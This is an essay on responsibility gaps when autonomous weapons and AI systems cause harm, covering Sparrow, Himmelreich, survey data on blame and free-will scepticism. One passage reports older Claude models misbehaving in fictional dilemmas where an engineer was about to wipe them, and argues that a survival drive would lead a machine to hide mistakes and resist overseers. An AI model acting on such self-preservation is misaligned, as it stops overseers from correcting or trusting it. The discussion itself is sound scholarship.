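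In a responsibility gap nobody is responsible, whereas in two more familiar problems somebody is, but it is hard to tell who or how much. Lauwaert and Oimann give an example of each in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*. If chewing gum sticks to your shoe, whoever dropped it is to blame, but you will never find them. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, so many people had made mistakes that it was hard to say how much responsibility each of them bore.

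Many wrongful attacks by autonomous weapons would leave no gap in responsibility. In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Oimann (2023) treats a case as easy when an engineer programs a weapon to target civilians or an operator launches one to carry out an unlawful attack. The hard cases are those in which a weapon does harm although no human intended the harm or was careless.

### Machines that learn

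Andreas Matthias, a computing specialist at the University of Kassel, first applied the term "responsibility gap" to machines. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. With an operating manual, the user can predict how a machine will behave, and so takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If someone burns the house down with an ordinary candle, they are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. But no manual can list everything that a learning machine will do.

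One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of a tall office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had been adjusting its own settings ever since it was installed. The delay is not simply a defect, because a machine that learns by trial and error can improve only if its designers allow it to make some errors.

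Matthias describes a gradual loss of control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find a mistake and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. If it keeps learning in use, it may behave differently after the tests. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

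The examples show convincingly that makers cannot predict each failure. They are weaker evidence that makers are not responsible, since people are often held responsible for dangers they knew about only in general terms. Matthias accepts that the lift company might be responsible for selling the system without adequate warnings, but he treats this as a different point, and several later replies to him depend on it.

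### The programmer, the commander and the machine

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine understood the situation and had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

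1. An army may use a weapon only if it can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths the weapon causes.
2. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible for what an autonomous weapon decides.
3. It would be unfair to hold the commander responsible for it.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So armies may not use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow bases step 1 on respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that any war will include some deaths for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

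If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, those who use it anyway take over the responsibility. A weapon that learns may also make choices its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, and Sparrow agrees when a weapon is merely unpredictable. An artillery officer knows that shells can land off target and is responsible for the decision to fire. But Sparrow thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the commander's orders influence but don't determine what it does. The more autonomous the weapon is, the greater the risk of punishing the commander for the weapon's decision.

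The last candidate for responsibility is the machine. An army could damage it or lock it up, but Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer and its suffering moved us as a person's does. Such a machine would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier. Armies want robots partly to avoid losing soldiers, so using such machines would defeat that purpose.

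Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster and enemies learn to jam the radio links. Even with human approval, it can be unclear how far a person is responsible, as when a fighter pilot fires at an icon that a computer has wrongly marked as hostile.

Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to explain how a machine could be free enough to excuse its commander and yet not free enough to be responsible itself. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. But the children do not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. This difficulty does not depend on their being unreliable, since a child assassin might be more likely than a bomb to kill the right person. Sparrow concludes that there is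 a region between mere tools and full moral agents, and that military robots will probably enter it and stay there.

The child soldier example may count against Sparrow. When a child soldier kills villagers, most people blame the commander who armed the child, and they blame him all the more for giving a decision about life and death to someone who could not be held responsible for it. International law makes it a war crime to recruit children under fifteen. Sparrow can reply that arming the child and killing the villagers are separate wrongs, and that the commander controlled only the first. The reply is fair, but it still leaves the commander responsible for a serious wrong.

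### Answering for the risk

Himmelreich argues that the commander's control over the risk is enough to make him responsible. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if he can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if he gave the order and would not occur if he didn't. A commander who sends a weapon to patrol a region controls whether there is a weapon in the air that might bomb something. He doesn't control whether it bombs a particular lorry, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another target or none.

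Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Unlike the killer, the officer has no malice, so Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The commander may have done nothing wrong, but still has to explain why the risk was worth taking, and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, which need not involve blame.

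The families of the dead crew may feel that this misses the point. They want to know why these men died, but the officer can explain only why he accepted a risk that some men like them would die. Himmelreich admits this. He sets out three claims that cannot all be true: the officer did not control this bombing, responsibility requires control, and the officer is responsible for this bombing. Himmelreich rejects the third. Philosophers who trace responsibility to earlier choices reject the second, and others reject the first by using a weaker definition of control. Rejecting any of the three avoids Sparrow's conclusion about the commander.

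Himmelreich leaves open the harder question of how improbable an outcome can be and still belong to the risk that the commander took. If tests showed that the weapon fails to recognise surrender one time in fifty, the commander accepted that risk when he launched it. But if it failed because of a combination of light and dust that no competent tester would have thought of, it seems strained to say that he accepted that too. Himmelreich replies that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong people. This is enough to make the commander answerable for the launch, but probably not to make him blameworthy for every freak result.

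The Australian philosopher Seumas Miller also locates responsibility in the decision to take the risk. Miller (2025) argues in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* that politicians or commanders who used a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. He accepts that there may still be a legal gap, because a court may have no rule under which to convict anyone.

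In a longer article, Miller uses a drone strike on a man burying a bomb to explain how people share responsibility. An analyst identifies the man, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own action, and all of them are jointly responsible for the death, because each acted with the others to bring it about. Armies can also create new responsibilities by redesigning these roles. If nobody has the duty to check whether a weapon recognises surrender, an army can give someone that duty, along with the training and time to carry it out.

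Miller would ban weapons that nobody can override. But he admits that a supervisor who could physically stop a weapon sometimes has no time to judge whether to do so, as when a single fast attacker approaches and civilians are nearby. He thinks it might be right to use the weapon even then, and places responsibility on the commanders who decided to deploy it.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard think that people take meaningful responsibility only if they accept it as a judgement on their own character, so assigning them a role is not enough. Since nobody can fully predict an autonomous weapon, those who build or use one must take what Taddeo and Blanchard call a "moral gambit", hoping that nothing terrible will happen and accepting that they will be responsible if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard think this is permissible for weapons meant to disable equipment or incapacitate people,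 but not for weapons meant to kill. This is an important qualification to the other replies, because an officer who volunteers to take the blame closes the responsibility gap but still exposes other people to a risk of death, which is greater than the risk to his own reputation.

### Can a machine break the chain?

Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, argues more generally that there are no responsibility gaps, because an autonomous weapon either is a real decision-maker or is not. If it is, it is responsible for its decisions, and it also has rights, or at least interests that we must take into account. If it isn't, the people who designed, built and used it are responsible.

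Robillard accepts the second option. He doubts that any AI system will ever be conscious, and regards an autonomous weapon as its programmers' intentions in physical form, a complicated collective action like many others. He also worries that talk of responsibility gaps may lead developers to believe they aren't responsible for the harm a machine causes, and so to take less care to prevent it.

Robillard's two options, as he states them, do not cover every case. Sparrow's child soldiers are a counterexample, because a child really does decide whether to shoot but is not fully responsible for that decision. List's account of free will allows something similar for machines, since it separates free will from the capacity for moral responsibility.

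However, the dilemma can be repaired by asking when another agent's choice clears someone of responsibility. If the officer lends his car to a sober adult friend who deliberately runs someone over, the friend's choice normally clears the officer. If he leaves a loaded pistol with a six-year-old, the child's choice does not clear him. The same is true if he lets a dangerous dog off its lead, although the dog decides whom to bite. The friend's choice makes a difference because the friend can recognise that killing is wrong and answer for it. So a machine whose choices could excuse its commander would apparently need those same abilities, which would make the machine itself a candidate for responsibility. With a machine in Sparrow's middle region, the commander would remain responsible, as the officer does when he leaves the pistol with the child.

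Some gaps could remain after this repair. A teenager is only partly responsible, and the teenager's choice might partly excuse the adult who handed over the weapon, so their shares might not add up to full responsibility. Ignorance may also excuse people, however simple the machine. If a careful officer launches a well-tested weapon and it fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, he is blameless because he could not have known, whether or not the weapon acted freely. Robillard accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, and points out that such accidents are not unique to autonomous weapons.

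Sparrow and Robillard both think we would owe moral consideration to a machine that could be responsible for its decisions, so sending it to its destruction for our convenience would be no more acceptable than sending a person.

### Is a gap always a loss?

Other philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps pose a special problem. Daniel Tigard distinguishes several things people do when they hold someone responsible, such as judging a person's character, demanding reasons and expressing blame. If one of these has no suitable target, the others still may. Investigators can demand reasons from the people who approved a weapon even if nobody deserves anger, and engineers can correct the machine. Peter Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say more precisely when they occur and to explain why they would be bad. If a machine causes fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers do,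 it is not obvious that the lack of a culprit for the remaining deaths should count against using it.

Sparrow can reply to Königs that we owe it to the dead for someone to take responsibility for killing them. But this duty is hard to weigh against saving lives. If the officer could save ten civilians by using a weapon that leaves nobody to blame for one death, most people in the danger area would presumably want him to use it.

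John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People often face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs or fails someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty for years whichever she saves. People cope by pretending the choice was not tragic, passing it to someone else, or making it and suffering afterwards. If a machine chose, nobody would have to bear that burden. This is attractive for a hospital that has already agreed on fair criteria. It is more worrying in war, where the burden of killing helps make soldiers hesitate, and where they may be able to avoid the choice by not attacking.

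Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think the debate has focused on the wrong gap. In their view, harm by an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators, so there is no gap in responsibility. They worry instead about machines that impose more risk than is morally acceptable. They call this a control gap, because the machine's control over its behaviour falls short of the guidance control it ought to imitate. The officer's weapon has a control gap if it cannot recognise surrender, even before it is deployed.

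This reply seems the most useful, because engineers can look for a control gap and repair it before anyone dies, whereas a responsibility gap becomes apparent only after the harm. Responsibility still matters, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the people who live with that risk can reasonably ask who decided and why.

### Whom people blame

The philosophers disagree about whom it would be fair to blame, which is a separate question from whom people actually blame. Danaher argued in 2016 that people want to punish someone for serious harm, even when a machine did it and nobody deserves punishment. He called this a retribution gap and warned that it could lead people to pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the law.

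Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a version of Sparrow's story. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and analysed the answers of the 307 who passed their checks. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. In half the versions, the pilot was an experienced human, and in the others it was an AI system that could make its own decisions. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

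People thought the bombing equally wrong whether a human or a machine did it. They held the human pilot more responsible than the machine, but the machine's average rating for moral responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the machine. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, the result was nearly the same whichever pilot had flown. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

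| Country | Participants | Human pilot rated more responsible than machine pilot | General rated more responsible for sending the machine | Difference for pilot and general together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 | 0.33 (not significant) |
| All three | 307 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.16 (not significant) |

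So when the pilot is a machine, people seem to shift some of the blame from the pilot to the general and leave the rest with the machine. Sparrow thought we typically balk at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible, but these participants mostly did not. Kneer and Christen see a danger in this, since a manufacturer or a general who deserved blame could encourage the public to blame the machine instead. They also say that people partly excuse the humans who work with machines. Their figures are more mixed, because the general who sent the machine got more blame than the general who sent Woods, though less than Woods himself.

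The study used one story in three rich countries and included no questions about programmers or the manufacturer. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people blamed machines less than humans in some situations and as much or more in others. Participants' willingness to blame EMEX2 is also no evidence that it is responsible, since they may have imagined it with malice or recklessness that no real system has. The experiment does suggest that people will continue to assign blame even when philosophers can find no proper target for it.

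### If nobody was ever responsible

Matthias sets determinism aside in a footnote, saying that the practical problems of assigning responsibility remain the same however that debate ends. Proponents of the determinism argument will disagree, and they have a better case here than usual, because if determinism removes responsibility from everyone, the responsibility gap has always covered all human conduct and machines do not widen it.

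Under Himmelreich's definition, a machine's action leaves a responsibility gap only if a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. If no person is ever responsible for anything, no machine's action can leave a gap. The proponent can accept that the officer has more control than a program, and need only claim that this control, however good, never makes him deserve blame.

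This is the strongest form of the determinism argument, but it also requires incompatibilism and a reason to think people are not free in some undetermined way. Someone persuaded by Pereboom or Galen Strawson can supply these, but most philosophers are not persuaded. The argument also removes only the objection that delegation leaves nobody who deserves blame. It does not show that the weapon will recognise surrender or that anyone can call it back.

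Determinism poses a problem for Sparrow's argument because he contrasts autonomous agents with agents whose actions are "determined" by their own nature or by the ends of others. If he means this literally and determinism is true, no weapon is autonomous, so no weapon can break the chain between the commander and the deaths. But no commander is autonomous either, and the chain leads back through the commander to causes that nobody chose. Sparrow also makes the weaker claim that a commander's orders do not determine what the weapon does. That can be true in a deterministic world, because the weapon's experience and surroundings also affect what it does. On this reading, his argument can still hold if determinism is true, but it becomes an argument about how much the commander can direct and foresee the weapon's actions.

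Some replies to Sparrow are also open to challenge from determinism. Himmelreich's definition mentions an order that the commander "can" give, and he assumes that the commander could also have chosen not to give it. Miller includes free will in the definition of human control and takes free will to involve at least the ability to do otherwise. Incompatibilists will deny that an officer whose actions were determined had these options, and compatibilists such as List will disagree.

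If compatibilism is true, a responsibility gap is a particular failure of knowledge or control. When the weapon kills the crew who raised their hands, investigators can look for someone who knew that it could not recognise surrender, or who approved it without testing for that. There is nobody to blame only if everyone took proper care and the weapon still failed. Armies can make such cases rarer with better tests, clear warnings, good records and a way to recall the weapon, all of which are matters of design.

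Supporters of delegation sometimes say that machines would narrow the responsibility gap. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, because fear, haste and faulty memory affect them. An AI system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, which gives investigators evidence for holding a commander responsible. This is a good argument for keeping records, but it is inconsistent with the claim that determinism excuses everyone. An audit trail can help show which commander was responsible only if some commanders are responsible for decisions that had prior causes. Danaher's case for welcome gaps is also unavailable to someone who denies all responsibility, since it offers relief from a burden that, on this view, nobody carries.

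A proponent of the determinism argument could say that "accountability" here just means finding out what went wrong and preventing it from happening again, which doesn't require anyone to deserve blame. That reply is consistent, but it concedes that determinism leaves one kind of responsibility intact, and people may need control over machines to exercise it. If they do, Step 3 of the argument is false, because it bases the whole value of human control on a kind of control that determined people lack.

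The proponent might instead argue that if people are responsible, machines make it easier to identify who is, and if they are not, machines don't reduce anyone's responsibility. This is consistent, but the first claim must now be defended without appealing to determinism. That claim depends on whether the records are accurate, whether investigators can understand them, and whether the commander knew enough to be responsible for what they show. It also supports a particular way of using machines, in which a commander remains in charge and the machine keeps the log.

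## If no one deserves blame, is human control still worth having?

Leaving a commander in charge while a machine keeps the log makes it easier to find out who decided what, even if free will sceptics are right that nobody ever deserves blame. Sceptics have thought hard about which practices could survive without deserved blame, and they would keep most of those that human control serves. This is a problem for the determinism argument, which should be at its strongest if the sceptics are right and compatibilists and libertarians are both wrong. Its third step is that human control matters only for the sake of a kind of control that people lack.

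### What sceptics deny

The dispute is about a kind of responsibility called basic desert. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom say that people who are responsible in this sense deserve the pain of blame or punishment just because they did wrong and knew, or should have known, that it was wrong. The desert is "basic" because it does not depend on any good the blame might do. Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas defend a milder view, on which wrongdoers deserve blame, but only because the practice of blaming them has good effects overall.

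The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (Caruso, 2018) describes a test for belief in basic desert. In it, an all-knowing judge decides how to treat people after they have died, when no penalty can protect anybody or improve anybody's behaviour. One officer knowingly bombed a school bus and another refused to. Anyone who thinks the judge should treat the officer who bombed the bus even slightly worse believes in basic desert.

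Sapolsky rejects basic desert because people do not control the biology and experience that produced their desires. He also points out that people used to blame schizophrenia on bad mothers and dyslexia on laziness, though complications around birth and unusual arrangements of brain cells explain them better. He expects biologists to keep finding such hidden causes. These examples show that people are often too quick to blame. They are weaker evidence that nobody ever deserves blame, because dyslexia excuses a slow reader by revealing a difficulty that other pupils do not have. It would take a separate argument to show that causes everyone shares also excuse people.

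Pereboom and Caruso argue that no one deserves blame, and their argument does not assume that determinism is true. If prior causes determine a choice, they think the person who makes it deserves blame no more than Professor Plum, a character in a thought experiment whom neuroscientists manipulate into committing murder. If the choice is undetermined, they argue that nothing about the person settles what is chosen. They accept that a person who caused decisions directly, as O'Connor describes, might have enough control to deserve blame, but they think our best physical theories rule out such a power.

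### What sceptics keep

Caruso and Pereboom distinguish several kinds of responsibility and keep those that do not require basic desert. The officer has role responsibility for checking the road because that is part of his job. A machine that clears landmines can have this kind too. The officer also has "take-charge responsibility", the philosopher Bruce Waller's term, if he takes on the mission and puts in the effort it requires. Whoever harms civilians through negligence can owe them compensation without deserving to suffer. The officer is also answerable for a strike he judged right. Other people may ask him why he approved it and, if his reasons were bad, ask for an apology or a change in his conduct.

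Pereboom gives three reasons for calling people to account in this way. It can protect people the wrongdoer threatens, help the two sides reconcile, and help the wrongdoer become a better person, which Pereboom calls moral formation. Philosophers call this forward-looking responsibility because, although the questions are about the past, the reasons for asking them concern the future.

Sapolsky insists that people can change even if their actions are determined, so criticism need not be pointless. He imagines three people who watch a film about a man who saved more than 1,500 others during the Rwandan genocide. Because of their different histories, one is moved for life, another remembers the camerawork, and the third remembers only that the cinema was hot and noisy. Criticism will likewise work better on some officers than on others. Self-knowledge can also help, as when a recovering alcoholic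 knows whether he can safely drink soda water in a bar or should stay out of bars altogether. Similarly, an officer who knows that grief makes him reckless can ask to come off duty.

For dangerous offenders, Pereboom and Caruso propose a quarantine model. Most people think the state may isolate someone with a deadly infection, even if that person has done nothing wrong, because people have a right to protect themselves and others. The same right would allow the state to detain a violent offender even if the offender does not deserve to suffer. The comparison also means that the state may not treat offenders more harshly than safety requires, so monitoring might be enough for a minor offence. The state should try to rehabilitate the people it detains, just as doctors try to cure patients in quarantine. Caruso also wants governments to prevent crime by improving education, mental health care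 and social justice.

This model would justify removing a commander who had ordered a massacre and detaining him for as long as he was dangerous. It is harder to apply to a commander whom investigators identify thirty years later, when he is frail and has no troops. Detaining him might deter others, and a sceptic can consistently care about deterrence. But the state would then be harming a man who is no longer dangerous in order to benefit other people, which Pereboom and Caruso hoped to avoid by appealing to self-defence. They could still support a public inquiry and compensation for the survivors. Anyone who thinks he should go to prison even if it would do no good is relying on basic desert.

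### Which purposes of human control need desert?

People want human control to reduce wrongful deaths, to ensure that someone can answer for each decision, to respect the people affected, and to keep the ability to change course. The first reason does not depend on whether anyone deserves praise or blame. If the officer notices the school bus and refuses the strike, the children survive whether or not he deserves credit.

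Explaining a decision does not require desert either. Investigators may learn more from the officer if he does not expect to suffer for being honest. The bereaved families can want the truth and an apology without believing in basic desert. They do need that belief if they want him to suffer because he caused suffering.

The officer can also respect his victims, in the sense of understanding that they are about to die, even if he could never deserve blame for killing them. Sparrow's demand that someone take responsibility for each death can be met only in part. Sceptics allow that a commander can take charge of an attack and accept a duty to explain it and repair the damage, but they deny that he can deserve retribution.

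The power to change course also doesn't depend on what anyone deserves. Ana lost her say over her mother's house when she authorised her brother to sell it, and that loss would matter to her even if nobody deserved praise or blame for the sale.

Retributive punishment for war crimes is the exception, because it aims to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve. If we kept the officer in charge only to have someone to punish, the sceptics would have removed our reason for doing so. That would be a strange reason anyway, since he would have the job mainly to take the blame. The sceptics' argument leaves the other purposes intact, so step 3 of the determinism argument is false even if the sceptics are right about desert.

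Ordinary people seem to make a similar distinction. In a 2014 study by Azim Shariff and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with a weaker belief in free will were less inclined to punish criminals for retribution, but their support for punishment that has good effects did not change.

### Does blame have to wait for metaphysics?

P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, thought we need not concede so much to the sceptics. In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, he described what he called the reactive attitudes, which include resentment when someone wrongs us, indignation when someone wrongs another person, gratitude, and guilt. He argued that we hold one another responsible because we have these attitudes, not because we have accepted a theory of free will, so proof of determinism would give us no reason to stop. The alternative, which he called the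 objective attitude, is to regard a person as something to manage or repair. He thought nobody could have a worthwhile friendship or marriage on those terms.

Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that Strawson's view reverses the usual order. Philosophers had generally assumed that we should first find out whether someone is responsible and then decide whether to hold them responsible. On Strawson's view, our practice of holding people responsible determines who is. The obvious objection is that toddlers would not become responsible if people started blaming them. Strawson's followers usually reply that blame must also be fitting. But it is hard to explain why blame does not fit a toddler without mentioning what toddlers cannot yet understand or control, and that brings back much of the old debate.

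Pereboom answers Strawson differently. He agrees that we should not treat people as objects, but denies that scepticism requires us to. We could respond to wrongdoing with disappointment, sorrow and a resolve to prevent it, and still tell the wrongdoer what was wrong. Someone who has done wrong could feel deep sorrow instead of guilt and be just as determined to change. We already thank small children for their kindness without supposing that they deserve praise in the basic sense. Pereboom accepts that we may be unable to avoid anger when someone close to us hurts us badly, but thinks we can refuse to let that anger justify harming them.

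Strawson seems right that people will not give up blame because of a theory, but that does not show that blame justifies making anyone suffer. Still, both philosophers think we should deal with wrongdoers as people who can listen and answer. The determinism argument leaves this out and treats the officer as a device that produces approvals and refusals.

### Can hard determinism tell us what to do?

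Hard determinism is the view that determinism is true and rules out free will. Nys and van Donselaar (2025) argue in *Punishing the Innocent?*, a paper from the AISB proceedings, that no moral advice follows from this view. They begin with a problem the philosopher Saul Smilansky raised for free will sceptics. If no offender deserves to lose their freedom, the state should compensate everyone it detains, perhaps by housing them in five-star resorts. This "funishment", as Smilansky calls it, would be ruinously expensive and would deter nobody.

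Nys and van Donselaar reply that hard determinism does not make offenders innocent. Jason Jones escaped a murder charge when his lawyers used his New York travel card to show that he had been miles from the scene. He was innocent because he was elsewhere, and he might have been guilty if he had been there. A hard determinist would excuse a killer for a different reason, which is that no one has free will. Nys and van Donselaar argue that people without free will would be neither guilty nor innocent, because those words would not apply to them, just as "alive" and "dead" do not apply to rocks. The state would therefore owe them no compensation for an injustice.

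Nys and van Donselaar's other argument uses the principle that "ought" implies "can": a person ought to do something only if they can do it. According to hard determinism, no one can ever do anything other than what they do. So the officer who bombed the bus could not have refused, and it is false that he ought to have. For the same reason, it is false that a court that punished him ought to have been more lenient. Nys and van Donselaar apply this reasoning to beliefs too. If a reader rejects the case for hard determinism, its author cannot say that the reader ought to have accepted it.

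If they are right, it cannot follow from determinism that an army ought to hand its decisions to machines, but sceptics also cannot say that it ought to keep people in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways sceptics can avoid this result. Waller rejects the principle that "ought" implies "can", and several experiments suggest that most people do not hold it either. Participants were willing to say that someone ought to do something they could not do, although they were reluctant to blame them for failing. Pereboom keeps a version of the principle but gives "ought" a weaker meaning. When he says that the officer ought to refuse, he means that refusing would be better and that he recommends it. The recommendation makes sense as long as nobody knows that the officer will approve the strike, and it may help to change his mind.

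Nys and van Donselaar suspect that such advice is only a "mental 'massage'", which exploits the fact that some people respond to arguments. Their suspicion seems unfair when the advice gives a true reason that the listener can check. Telling the officer that there are children on the bus may cause him to refuse, but unlike the drug in his coffee, it does so by informing him.

They are right, however, that scepticism supplies no values of its own. They imagine a regime that executes a randomly chosen citizen as a warning to lawbreakers. When she protests that she has done nothing wrong, the regime replies that desert is irrelevant. Pereboom and Caruso can object that she threatens nobody, so the right of self-defence does not permit harming her. That right is compatible with scepticism but does not follow from it. The same is true of the value of human control, so people have to defend human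 control by pointing to what it protects.

In *Beyond free will*, another paper from the AISB proceedings, Ting Huang (2025) accepts that people have no free will and tries to keep what is useful in responsibility under the name "consequence for action". On this view, a person is a system that turns inputs into actions, and the prospect of a penalty is one more input, which society supplies to influence behaviour. This explains how accountability could work in a deterministic world but not which behaviour society should encourage, so Huang's proposal also needs values from elsewhere.

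### Does doubting free will make people behave worse?

Smilansky also worries that people who stopped believing in free will might behave so badly that philosophers should keep the truth to themselves. If he is right, an officer who accepted the determinism argument might take less care over each strike.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008). In the first experiment, some students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick saying that free will is an illusion, and others read a neutral passage. They then did mathematics problems on a computer. The researchers told them that because of a glitch the answer would appear unless they pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know whether they had. Students who had read that free will is an illusion cheated 14.00 times on average, compared with 9.67 times for the others.

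The Dutch psychologist Rolf Zwaan repeated the experiment with many more people and found no such effect. Why Evolution Is True's *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating?* (2013) quotes his figures. Cheating averaged 4.53 among those who read the passage against free will and 5.97 among the others. This difference was in the opposite direction from the original result and small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.158). Vohs and Schooler had also found a correlation of 0.53 between beliefs about free will and cheating, but in Zwaan's data it was 0.03.

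Later attempts had similar results. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020) ran five studies of 162 to 982 participants each and described their efforts as "largely unsuccessful". In *Many Labs 5*, researchers tested whether an earlier replication had failed because its text was hard to follow and its questionnaire unreliable. They gave some of their 621 participants improved materials and still found no effect on cheating.

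*Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (2022) combines 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will weakened people's belief in it by a fairly small amount (about 0.29 standard deviations, according to an earlier draft), but the researchers found no evidence that this affected how people behaved. In *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, Damien Crone and Neil Levy compared people's existing beliefs with their conduct in four studies. Participants who considered it important to be moral were generally more generous and cheated less, but belief in free will made no such difference. A possible explanation for such results, from Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), is that people do not seem to consult their general beliefs about free will when they judge a particular wrongdoer.

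Caruso reports in *Free Will Skepticism and Its Implications* that the passage by Crick has also been criticised because it may give readers the impression that their beliefs and choices have no effect on what they do. Most sceptics do not believe this. Nahmias and Murray suspected that their students had made the same mistake and confused determinism with bypassing. An officer who believed his choices had no effect might well stop checking the road, but determinism would not have given him a reason to stop.

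So there is little reason to fear that reading about determinism makes people dishonest. But the experiments changed beliefs only slightly and usually measured the effects straight away, so they cannot show what would happen if an army taught its officers for years that nobody is ever to blame.

### Can people hold a machine to account?

Forward-looking responsibility seems to suit machines better than basic desert, because it aims at improvement and does not require anyone to suffer. A supporter of delegation could therefore accept all the forward-looking responsibility that the sceptics want to keep and argue that a machine can provide it too. The table applies Pereboom's three aims to a commander and an AI model that have each caused a wrongful strike.

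| Aim | With a commander | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Suspend or remove him | Switch the model off or restrict its use |
| Moral formation | Criticise and train him | Retrain the model and test it again |
| Reconciliation | He explains, apologises and helps to make amends | The people who used it explain and make amends, perhaps with its records |

Protection may be easier with the model because engineers can withdraw every copy at once, whereas removing one commander leaves others with the same fault in place. Moral formation is less certain with the model. A commander who accepts that he ignored a surrender may see that he also ignores other signs that people are harmless. Retraining may have a similar effect on the model, but good conduct does not always carry over to new situations, so the engineers have to check.

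Huang doubts that the prospect of being held to account can influence current AI models as it influences commanders, because the models do not care whether anyone shuts them down. This is not certain, since older Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where an engineer was about to wipe them. Whatever caused that behaviour, it suggests that giving a machine a survival instinct would be a risky way to make it accountable. A machine that wanted to avoid being switched off would have a reason to behave well, but also a reason to hide its mistakes and resist the people who found them.

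The essay on punishing robots in The Gradient proposes a safer mechanism, in which engineers give military robots "machine guilt", an internal state that represents what the robot did wrong and how serious it was. Blame would trigger this state, which would make the robot revise how it evaluates similar actions. The robot would not need to feel anything. People could also "punish" it by disabling or destroying it in a way that expressed condemnation. The essay argues that most good reasons for punishing people would still apply, such as deterring others, restoring trust and teaching the offender. The desire to see a wrongdoer in pain would not apply, but according to the essay, that is a reason to question the desire.

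People may be ready to treat robots in this way. The essay cites a study in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly told participants they had lost. About 65 per cent held it accountable to some extent, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the participants' reaction shows only how a robot can appear to people, not that blame could improve it.

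The essay also concedes that engineers could build a robot that corrected itself as soon as someone pointed out a mistake, without any punishment. Holding such a robot to account would be hard to distinguish from repairing it. A sceptic might say the same about training a commander, but a commander can dispute the criticism. He may know that smoke hid the white flag, or that headquarters had told him to expect a false surrender, and the inquiry may have to change its conclusion. A machine that could give its own reasons and correct its critics would be answerable in a similar way. If it instead changed whenever someone marked its decision as wrong, it would also pick up its critics' mistakes.

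Reconciliation is the hardest of the three aims to transfer to a model. A model can write an apology, but the families of the men who surrendered may want to hear from someone who understands what they have lost, and to know that the people who sent the weapon will act differently. The other two aims also depend on people. Somebody has to notice that the model ignores surrender, decide that this is a fault rather than an acceptable risk, and have the power to retrain the model or take it out of service. If nobody can do these things, the army cannot hold the model to account even in the sense that sceptics accept.

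## What changes in practice when decisions go to machines?

We can't tell from determinism whether anything is lost when people delegate decisions to machines, because that depends partly on the results. Researchers have to observe what people ask machines to do, how carefully they check the machines' work, and whether people or machines make more mistakes.

### Asking a machine to cheat

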